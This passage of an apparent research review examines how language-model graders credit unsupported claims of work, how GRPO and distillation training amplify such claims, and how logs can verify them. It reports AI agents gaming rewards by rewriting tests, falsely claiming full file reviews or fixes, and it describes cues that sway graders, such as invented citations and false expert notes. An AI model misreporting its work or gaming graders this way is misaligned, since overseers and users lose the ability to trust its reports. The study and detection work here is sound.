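- In 34.6%, the grader treated something unstated as stated. About half of these credits were for a claim that the answer never made but that seemed to follow from the context. Most of the rest were for a recommendation without the reason that the criterion required.
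- In 29.4%, the grader matched too loosely. Usually it accepted the right topic in place of the particular fact, and sometimes a related idea in place of the one required.

Only the middle group is strictly inference, but in all three the grader gave credit for something that wasn't there. In the first group, which made up a third of all the wrong credits, the grader also broke an instruction to answer false if any part of a criterion was missing. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training, which suggests that a better grader makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

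The study is only indirect evidence about claims of work, because none of these categories isolates them. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 which requirement the grader had failed to enforce, not what in the answer had misled it. A wrong credit for "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived" could therefore have been classified as a missing reason or a loose match. A grader that supplies missing content from context probably does so more readily when the answer names that content and says it is present. Asking the same model whether each answer claimed to have met the criterion would show roughly how often wrongly credited answers made such a claim.

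### Graders defer to what they are told

Other experiments give the grader misleading information or a cue that shouldn't affect the verdict, and measure how often the verdict changes. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) gave two models 100 pairs of labelled answers to everyday questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42 times when the labels were swapped. Labels attributing one answer to a human expert and the other to an unknown source had a smaller effect, 62 against 44. Gemini 2.5 Flash also preferred the newer date, by 58 to 42.

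The models gave a short reason for each choice, praising clarity or completeness. No reason mentioned a label in any condition. The required format put the choice before the reason, so the reason may have come too late to influence the choice. *Autorubric* requires a reason with every verdict but warns that such reasons are rationalisations after the fact. Someone who audits a grader by reading its explanations could therefore miss its reliance on a claim.

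Claimed evidence seems to sway graders much more than a confident tone. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired right and wrong answers to factual questions in two sets of 500 pairs. The first set gave the wrong answer invented citations and left the right one plain. In the second, the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant. Both sets drew on the same benchmark, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

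| Grader | Right choice, invented citations | Right choice, confident tone | Right choice, invented citations and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 90.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2% | 92.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 74.8% |

Gemma did no better than chance against invented citations. A claim such as "I compared the three trials and verified each figure" is more like an invented citation than a bold tone, because it implies that evidence exists. When the researchers asked the graders to review their own verdicts for bias, the graders typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the statement false, but still called the original verdict unbiased. Claude corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes through this review, whereas a warning before the first verdict corrected 62.

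Giving graders the real evidence doesn't reliably prevent this. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether graders notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. The graders had the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some conditions they also had a line from an official-looking record. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each grader caught.

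| Grader | Documents only | Record added | Record marked as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The graders had good reason to rely on the record. When it was complete, they caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations and raised fewer false alarms about documents that were still valid. The warning restored the catches but also the false alarms, which suggests that the graders switched from following the record to disregarding it, without really weighing it against the documents. In a later, exploratory run, Shah and colleagues let the graders report a conflict between the record and the other evidence, and Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors. It had apparently detected many of the contradictions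 that it left unreported when the list of permitted findings had no option for them.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested graders that could run code, query databases and open files. The researchers added one false sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that a grader had otherwise got right, depending on the model and the kind of task. In one example, the grader confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, then failed the run, as the supposed expert had. In between two thirds and three quarters of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the grader investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words, and then gave the opposite verdict. These models were also slightly more likely to follow the false claim when they had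 investigated for longer, while the two open-weight models were slightly less likely to.

Brown and colleagues' results suggest that a note from an outside expert sways a grader more than a claim by the model being graded, which has an obvious interest in the result. The note had about half the effect when it was placed in the middle of the transcript, as if the graded model had written it. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes alleging failure also overturned more correct verdicts than notes alleging success, which is what a model does when it praises its own work. But a line like "this response is accurate and complete" is a flat, unhedged assertion, and flat assertions moved the grader far more than requests to check something, while "definitely" moved it more than "might".

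*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that claims of progress sway graders even when the recorded actions are unchanged, and that warning the graders helps only in part. Graders don't always defer, though. Shah and colleagues cite work in which graders often ignored a wrong reference answer they were given. Warnings can also prevent useful corrections. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line instruction not to rely on earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% of correct verdicts to 5%, but it also cut helpful ones, in which the note corrected a mistaken verdict, from 30% to 12%.

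### When a claim stops carrying information

Trusting a claim can be reasonable if the people or models who make it have usually done the work. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose half of all answers come from a model that checked for drug interactions. Of those that did the check, 60% mention it, and of those that didn't, 10% say they did. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a claim is true:

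odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim if checked) / P(claim if not checked) = 1 × 0.60 / 0.10 = 6

Odds of six to one are a probability of 6/7, or 86%. In a batch of 100 answers, a grader that credits every claim will give 35 credits, and 30 of them will be right.

Now suppose training has made the sentence common, so that 90% of answers include it whether or not the model checked. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.90, which is 1, so the odds stay even and the claim no longer carries any information. Under the same rule, the grader now gives 90 credits, and 45 of them are wrong, compared with five before. Models might also check less often because the sentence earns the points by itself. With only 20 real checks in 100 answers, the grader would credit 18 true claims and 72 false ones.

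A model grader's weights are fixed, so it doesn't learn to trust the claim less as the claim becomes common. Each call normally contains one answer, so the grader also can't compare that answer with the others, which end in the same way. A person grading a stack of 100 answers would probably notice the repetition by the tenth.

Nobody has measured the 60% and the 10% for a real model. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' results with GPT-4o-mini, the grader stayed the same while its new credits became less and less reliable, as the example predicts. With GPT-OSS-120B they didn't become less reliable, so the decline isn't inevitable. A grader that looks for the bleeding risk itself is less affected when "I checked" is no longer evidence of checking.

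The same thing may happen to subtler cues than an explicit claim. Zhu and colleagues studied a small open model, Tulu 3.1 8B, at different stages of its training. They looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that model raters had accepted when shown only the final answer. Once the raters read the justifications, they rejected 72% of these answers after supervised fine-tuning, but only 60% after the next stage, which trains a model towards responses that raters prefer. The researchers suspect that this later stage made every justification more fluent and removed the signs that had revealed which ones were wrong.

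### Do people make the same mistake?

Some of these errors are much older than language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* traces the halo effect to studies of human raters by Thorndike in 1920 and Cooper in 1981. People also show something similar to deference when they use AI advice. Zhu and colleagues summarise several studies, the earliest from 2021, in which an explanation made people more likely to agree with a model's answer whether or not it was right.

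Their own experiment with people was small, but its result was less discouraging. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English each judged eight answers with a written justification and eight without. They were right 80.9% of the time with the justification and 83.6% without it. That is a difference of around four judgements out of about 150 in each condition, so the justifications made no clear difference either way. The model raters agreed with the students moderately well (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

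The experiment didn't vary the time available, so it doesn't show what people do in a hurry. A marker with a long checklist and thirty scripts to finish would plausibly start matching words too, and would welcome a sentence saying that the checks were done. A fair test would give markers the same answers with and without that sentence, under a tight time limit and a loose one.

Slowing people down may not fully solve the problem either. In the earlier work that Zhu and colleagues review, prompts that forced people to stop and think reduced their overall reliance on AI advice but didn't make them better at telling when to rely on it. The graders in Brown and colleagues' study responded to the warning in much the same way.

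## Why does training favour the claim over the work?

Accepting some empty claims does more harm when the grader is used in training, because training can make those claims more common. If "I checked for interactions" appears more often in the higher-scoring answers than in the rest, the policy learns to write it more often. This can happen even if the model has no goals and doesn't recognise that the sentence is false. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that cheat at programming tasks, says of reward hacking that "No hidden agenda is required — only a loophole," and distinguishes it from scheming, where a model pursues goals of its own.

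### One group of eight answers

GRPO turns each answer's reward, r_i, into an advantage, which measures how far the reward lies above or below the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, and the effect is larger the further the advantage is from zero.

In an example with invented scores, two of eight answers to one prompt do the work, three only claim to have done it, and three do neither. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.263.

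| Type of answer | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work | 2 | 0.7 | +0.28 |
| Only claims to have done it | 3 | 0.9 | +1.04 |
| Does neither | 3 | 0.3 | −1.23 |

Training reinforces each answer that only claims to meet the criteria almost four times as strongly as each answer that does the work. The claim scores higher because it can cover every criterion at once, while a real attempt usually misses something. In Wang and colleagues' Boltzmann example, the answer that only described a derivation outscored the one that wrote out the formulas.

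The working answers still gain a little in this group, because they beat the three that do neither. That needn't last. Suppose the weak answers have disappeared a few rounds later, leaving six claims and two real attempts with the same rewards as before. The mean is now 0.85 and the standard deviation about 0.087, so the claims get +0.58 and the real attempts get −1.73. Training now suppresses answers that it used to reinforce, although their score is still 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the effect, since it turns a small gap in score into a large advantage when a group's scores are close together. (Some versions of GRPO leave out this division, and Wang and colleagues used a variant with its own normalisation, so the exact numbers differ between projects.)

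Khalifa and colleagues saw real solutions lose ground like this in programming. Some of their models abandoned correct solutions and cheated instead.

Training would also reinforce an answer that does the work and adds the claim. But once the claim alone earns the marks for a criterion, doing the work for that criterion adds nothing to the reward, so the policy can stop doing it without lowering its score.

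### The same sentence fits every question

As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same value, so a derivation, a heading and a closing claim all get the same push. Over many prompts, the words that high-scoring answers share therefore gain the most. A partition function belongs in answers to only a few questions about statistical physics, while "The full derivation is provided" would fit thousands of the 29,000 or so questions in RubricHub Science. The pushes from all those prompts add up on the same few words.

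Real skills also carry over between prompts, or this kind of training would never work. A model rewarded for writing out one derivation may get better at derivations in general. But each derivation requires many different correct steps, whereas claiming to have done one takes a single sentence that the model can already write.

Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known faults in a grader and measured how easily Qwen3-4B could produce the features the grader rewarded. They prompted the model for each feature 300 times. It praised its own answer in 95% of trials and used the favoured words in all of them, but produced a rigid three-part format in only 66%. During training, the format was also the only feature that spread slowly once the model had found it. Nobody ran the same test on real work, but a model this size would presumably produce a correct derivation on request much less than 95% of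 the time.

A general claim such as "All the requested points are covered" also doesn't depend on which criteria the rubric contains. It might therefore keep earning marks even if a developer drops criteria at random during training, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does.

A grader's mistakes matter less when they follow no pattern. Suppose it credits one empty answer in five by chance. Nothing in the text predicts which one, so training doesn't favour any particular phrase. If it instead credits the empty answers that end with "I checked", training reinforces that phrase every time. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and automatic checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it. In one study they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions,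 and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. This tolerance varies between models, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

### Where the first claims come from

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already writes at least occasionally. If a proportion p of answers contain a claim, the chance that a group of eight includes at least one such answer is 1 − (1 − p)^8. That is under 1% when one answer in a thousand makes the claim, about 8% when one in a hundred does, and 57% when one in ten does. The algorithm therefore has far more chances to reward the claim if the policy already makes it often when training starts.

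Some of these claims appear before the model has had any special preparation. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-4B was already praising its own answers occasionally in the first 60 steps, long before it did so often.

Wang and colleagues suggest another source of the behaviour in the run where they flagged 75.2% of answers. The prompt used to get example answers from the teacher included the instruction "Maximize the total score". It forbade any mention of the rubric, points or scoring, but not sentences like "every step is fully justified". Given these instructions, a teacher may well add such sentences to otherwise good answers. The student would then copy them during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning would amplify them because the grader gives credit for them.

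Even if few of the teacher's answers contained such claims, the student would have plenty to copy. The science questions yield about 116,000 examples at the default of four teacher answers per prompt, so if 1% contained such a claim, there would be more than 1,100 of them.

Wang and colleagues say only that this "may" have happened, and they did not isolate its effect. They don't report how many claims the teacher's answers contained, or any run in which they deleted the claims and trained again. They also trained models with reinforcement learning alone, but they give no flag rate for those models, which would have been a useful comparison. The Boltzmann answer fits this explanation awkwardly, because it ended with a claim to meet "the rubric criteria", the kind of mention that the teacher's prompt prohibited. Either the teacher did not always follow the prompt or the policy arrived at that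 line some other way.

In the second SFT run, the model drifted into outlines even though its teacher had not been instructed to maximise the score. That instruction may have affected which shortcut the model learned, but removing it didn't prevent one.

Khalifa and colleagues ran the missing experiment, though for cheating in code. Their models receive a number puzzle in one file and the test that checks the solution in another, and can edit both files. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the example solutions. When it couldn't solve a puzzle, it sometimes rewrote the test so that anything would pass. The researchers kept the 15,599 examples that passed, as many developers would. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats.

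Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning on these examples. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on the examples and repeated the training. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B almost never cheated at first, but they began to within 100 steps and at their peak cheated on 80–90% of answers. When the researchers removed the small number of cheats from the examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating stayed near zero throughout the training.

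The result doesn't hold for every model. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after seeing the bad examples, and two other models cheated without seeing them, so the examples aren't necessary for cheating. Editing a test file is also different from writing a false sentence.

However, the study suggests a way to trace where claims come from. Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained on the teacher's cheats, cheated by rewriting the test, as the teacher had. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat by itself, changed the puzzle's target number instead. If a policy's claims closely matched its teacher's in wording, that would support Wang and colleagues' explanation.

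### What on-policy distillation changes

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from the teacher's next-token probabilities for the student's own text, whereas fine-tuning gives it a single correct token at each point in the teacher's. Suppose the student has written "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises your risk of". The teacher might give 60% to "bleeding", 25% to "serious" and 10% to "internal", and the student learns to spread its own probabilities in the same way. The training loss at each position is:

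loss = sum over tokens v of p_teacher(v) × log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Wang and colleagues computed it over the teacher's 256 most probable tokens.

*On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the method with a chess analogy. Learning from a teacher's finished texts is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice rarely reaches, whereas on-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves.

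Wang and colleagues think that distillation may pass on fewer claims because the student never has to reproduce a complete answer by the teacher, including its ending. This is plausible but not obvious, because the student's own answer also reaches a point where it could stop. If the teacher gives a 5% probability there to a sentence beginning "This response", the student will learn to do the same. Distillation should therefore pass on fewer claims only if the teacher is less likely to make them when continuing text it didn't write.

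The teacher's instructions might also have differed. Wang and colleagues report that the SFT teacher was prompted to maximise the score, but they don't say whether the distillation teacher was too. If it wasn't, the instruction could explain the difference between the runs better than the method does.

Distillation can pass on bad habits in other settings. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher whose probabilities favoured overlong, repetitive answers. Its student concentrated on a narrow set of these faults and didn't learn to reason like the teacher.

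A rival explanation is that supervised fine-tuning narrows what the model samples, which could favour claims even if the teacher wrote none. Wang and colleagues found that models with more supervised fine-tuning tended to stop improving earlier in reinforcement learning, and that their next-token choices varied less. A model that rarely samples a better derivation has few honest ways to raise its score, so answers containing claims would more often outscore the others in their group. Gupta and Joshi's review offers some support. It describes a study in which models could tamper with the program that evaluated them, and cheating succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. Fine-tuning a student on the same teacher answers with only the claims deleted would help separate the two explanations. If claims still took over during reinforcement learning, the teacher's wording probably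 wasn't the main cause.

### When all eight answers get full marks

In the SFT run, 41.2% of the groups had eight perfect scores by step 600. Every reward in such a group equals the group mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. If one answer contained a complete derivation and the other seven only claimed to, the rubric score would not cause the algorithm to reinforce the complete answer over the others.

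Saturation of this kind stops the claim from being reinforced further in those groups, but it also removes any pressure against it. Other parts of the reward can still separate the answers. For example, Wang and colleagues penalised overlong answers, and a full derivation is more likely to exceed the limit than a one-sentence claim to have included it. Where the penalty applied, it may therefore have favoured the claim.

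All eight answers in a group may get equal scores because they are all right, and Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. The equal scores are suspicious here because the run's mean score fell by about half on regrading. Wang and colleagues don't give a separate regraded score for the saturated groups, so we don't know how many of those perfect scores were deserved.

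Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied saturation under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about training step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, and learning stalled well below the level reached with a correct checker.

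Other versions of the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Its final accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's review. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, but the right answer is 79.637.

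That second habit is close to a claim of work, since the answer presents the result of a program that never ran. The checker rewarded only the word, but the model picked up a whole way of answering along with it. The damage from a phrase like "the distribution is derived" may similarly depend on how the rest of the answer changes. If the model adds the phrase to a real derivation, the derivation may survive, as the arithmetic did after "Certainly", but if the model writes the phrase instead of the derivation, the work is lost as well.

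### When a policy finds a flaw in its grader

The best evidence on timing for rubric graders comes from CHERRL, an experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues. They rewarded four features (self-praise, particular words, a format and a tone), testing each separately on both sets of prompts. The policy learned to exploit the 0.5 bonus in six of the eight runs, and the rubric score without the bonus then stopped rising or fell. To check that this clean score was a fair measure of quality, two of the researchers hand-graded answers from 24 points in training. Their scores differed from the clean grader's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

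The researchers expected a feature to take off sooner if it tended to appear in good answers. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, counting an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5:

odds ratio = (odds of the feature in good answers) / (odds of the feature in the other answers)

A value of 1 means no association. A value of 0.53 means that if 10% of the poor answers praise themselves, only about 5.6% of the good ones do.

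| Planted feature | Prompts | Odds ratio | Step at which it took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Words such as "empower" | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Phrases such as "feel free" | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Polite or reassuring sign-offs | Health | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each set of prompts, the features with lower odds ratios began their rapid rise later. Wang, Hao and colleagues explain that ordinary training makes good answers more common, along with any feature that tends to appear in them. This initially worked against self-praise, but the bonus eventually outweighed that effect.

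With only three runs per set of prompts, the pattern could be partly luck. The researchers argue that it also holds for bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but their figures don't really show this. They repeated two of the runs at these sizes, the format with instructions and the favoured phrases with health questions. The format had the higher odds ratio at both sizes but took off much later than the phrases, at step 316 against 133 with the 0.3 bonus and at step 262 against 70 with the 1.0 bonus. The different prompts may account for the reversal, but the odds ratio clearly isn't the only thing that matters.

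How often the feature appears at the start probably matters too. The policy never exploited two of the bonuses, one for sign-offs in the instruction-following prompts and one for the format in the health prompts. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect both features were too rare there for the model to find in the time available. Egashira and colleagues tested frequency more directly by using many different three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases that went with wrong answers made training collapse. Rare phrases spread if they went with right answers and faded if they went with wrong ones.

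By that last finding, self-praise should have faded if it was rare, but in CHERRL it took over. Training length may explain the difference, since Egashira and colleagues' runs lasted only about 500 steps and self-praise needed more than 450 to start spreading quickly. The rewards also differed. Egashira and colleagues' checker gave only 0 or 1, so a correct answer gained nothing from including the trigger, whereas in CHERRL self-praise added 0.5 to the reward for good and bad answers alike.

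The habit started earlier when the bonus was larger. In the health run with favoured phrases, it started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. The false sentence in the ibuprofen example was worth 0.40, which is within this range. But CHERRL offers its bonus on every prompt, while an ordinary grader credits a claim on only some prompts. That inconsistency may give some protection. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

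## Can claims of searching, testing or checking be compared with a record of the work?

When a model works through tools, a grader who has the log can check claims such as "I verified the sources", "all tests pass" or "I compared both datasets" against it. Access to such records seems to help a lot. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for making earth-science data safer for AI agents to use, cites an experiment in which a language model looked for planted flaws in the methods of automated research. The model's accuracy was 55% with only the finished paper and 82% when it also had the logs and code.

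### Checking one claim against a log

Suppose someone asks an agent with a search tool whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. The agent replies that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and adds, "I verified this against three sources." The log contains one search, for "ibuprofen warfarin interaction", which returned ten results, each with a title and two lines of text. The agent didn't open any of them.

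The first step is to extract the claim and split it into parts. This claim has an action (verifying), a number (three) and a target (the bleeding risk).

Next, the grader works out what the log should contain if the claim is true. Here, the agent should have successfully loaded at least three pages from different sources before writing its answer, and each page should have returned text about the two drugs together. It helps to decide this before reading the log, because most logs contain something that could be mistaken for a check.

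The grader then looks for those entries. This log has a search but no page loads, so the claim fails.

If the entries exist, the grader still has to check whether the results support the conclusion. Suppose the agent had opened three pages, but the first returned an error and the second was about aspirin. The log would show three page loads, but at most one source for the bleeding risk.

The medical advice is correct in both versions, so it should still earn marks on a content criterion. The verdict applies only to the claim of verification. The search results may have mentioned bleeding, and if they did, "three search results mention this risk" would have been an accurate report. A "cannot assess" verdict is also useful when a claim is too vague to test or the log may be missing entries.

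### How often do current agents report work they didn't do?

The most direct evidence concerns claims to have read files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five reviewing tasks, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files were small enough for every model to read at once, and the prompt asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

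A program used the log to work out which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files. The table gives the number of runs with each outcome for the eight proprietary models. Each had 100 runs except Gemini, which refused three of the tasks and had 40.

| Model | Read every file | Missed files and admitted it | Missed files and didn't mention it | Missed files but claimed a full review |
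|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |

Across all twelve models, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They claimed a full review in 409 of those 774 runs and admitted the gap in only 152. The models misled users in different ways. Grok rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the unread files. Claude Opus 5 always said something about how much it had read, but it often falsely claimed a full review.

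These rates probably don't apply to everyday work. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 work reports with the earlier messages and tool calls from the same sessions. They sampled the reports from coding sessions that developers had recorded and made public. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent hadn't run a test. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels. The sessions came from early adopters working on public code, so the rate may differ in companies.

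Research agents also often fail such checks. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark in which an agent reads a scientific paper, carries out a follow-up study and submits its own paper with the code and logs. Nine agents attempted fifteen tasks each, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity checks. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) breaks the verdicts down by criterion. Submissions failed the criteria that compared the paper with the code 52% of the time, and those about what the agent had run 26% of the time. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions where the agent had run nine.

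GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the integrity checks on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. Astra was also the judge, which is an obvious reason for suspicion, but Claude Opus 5.5 also found OpenAI's agents the cleanest when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had it regrade 30 of the submissions. Opus passed 12 of the 30 and Astra had passed 6, so the ranking of developers seems more reliable than the pass rates.

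Developers' own figures are harder to compare. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But in Smyth and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of its runs. The two tests measure different things, but they show that a low rate on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

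OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so they don't measure how often either model falsely reported its work.

None of these studies shows that training with rubrics caused the false reports. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work, but they didn't test this. They cite OpenAI's explanation that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The previous section describes this mechanism, though it isn't clear whether those graders used rubrics.

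### Real work with an overstated result

It is harder to catch an agent overstating what its work achieved than claiming an action that never happened. Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 235 of these (69%), the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after making real edits and passing real tests. Only 13 (4%) misreported which actions the agent had taken or when.

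In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated hadn't changed. Another agent ran a fault-finding tool on some code and kept only one line of its output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but the line meant only that the tool had finished without changing anything, and a later check found an error.

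A grader that only looked for the push or the check in the log would have accepted both reports. Such cases may be less common than this set of claims suggests, because it includes only problems that users noticed. A user will complain if a pull request still shows conflicts, but has little reason to doubt a claim like "I also reviewed the settings file."

A log can confirm that an agent ran a check even when the agent's conclusion is wrong. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of repair tasks for agents, includes an experiment in which an outside process broke a database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after running a test that succeeded before the fault returned. The benchmark's own test of the database exposed the false conclusions. On the normal version of the task, the agent repaired the fault and reported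 it correctly in all 17 runs, so the false reports look more like overconfidence than an attempt to deceive.

A language model can do much of this comparison if it has detailed instructions. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that goes through a report claim by claim, compares each with the session record and looks for the kinds of error they had found. They compared it with the same model, given the same records and asked simply whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The published percentages imply these counts for 2,356 claims, of which 484 were unfaithful:

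| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 289 | 195 | 78 |
| Detector with detailed instructions | 421 | 63 | 42 |

The detector caught more and raised fewer false alarms. The team that built it also wrote the labels used to test it, so another team's labels might give a less favourable result.

One of the false alarms came from comparing a claim too strictly with the log. An agent reported that installing some packages had created a file. The log showed that the file didn't exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded, and installation normally creates the file. The detector still flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

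### Tracing a number to the run that produced it

A result in a research report, such as "the error fell to 0.045", also implies a record of a run that produced that number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for that run in the files submitted with *Into the Unknown* papers. The program uses no language model, so persuasive wording can't affect its results.

Searching an agent's result files for a reported number barely works as a check, because the files can contain thousands of values and most numbers turn up somewhere. In the researchers' tests, this method accepted between 87% and 95% of the numbers that had no proper source.

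Their program therefore also compares words. For each matching value, it takes the set of words around the number in the paper, C, and the set of words in the value's label and file path, E, and calculates:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words across both sets. Suppose the paper's sentence has nine relevant words, the label has four, and they share three. The score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32, which is above the program's threshold of 0.12. If they shared only one word, the score would be 1 / (√12 × √9), or about 0.10, and the number would fail.

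The program then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the original number only if that number scores higher than every altered one. Without this comparison, a file full of similar results could seem to support almost any value.

One paper reported that "the high-density half-chain entropy rises" to 0.8749 bits. This matched a value of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, and the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11. The program didn't certify the number, and the people who checked it agreed that it came from the wrong source.

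The researchers labelled 211 reported results by hand, without seeing the program's verdicts:

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 78 | 80 |
| Not traceable to the right result | 7 | 46 |

Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 (92%) were traceable, but 80 of the 126 that it didn't certify were traceable too. A developer who treated "not verified" as "false" would reject those 80 to catch 46 untraceable ones. The sample deliberately included extra certified numbers, so the results have to be weighted to represent whole papers. With that weighting, the program certifies only about 23% of the results, and between 57% and 72% of the rest are probably traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend sending uncertified numbers to a person for review.

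They also found that few of the bad numbers were clearly invented. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as if it were an average error, and another credited the new method with a score from the method it was meant to beat. The other six didn't appear in any suitable file, though an agent could have calculated them without saving the result.

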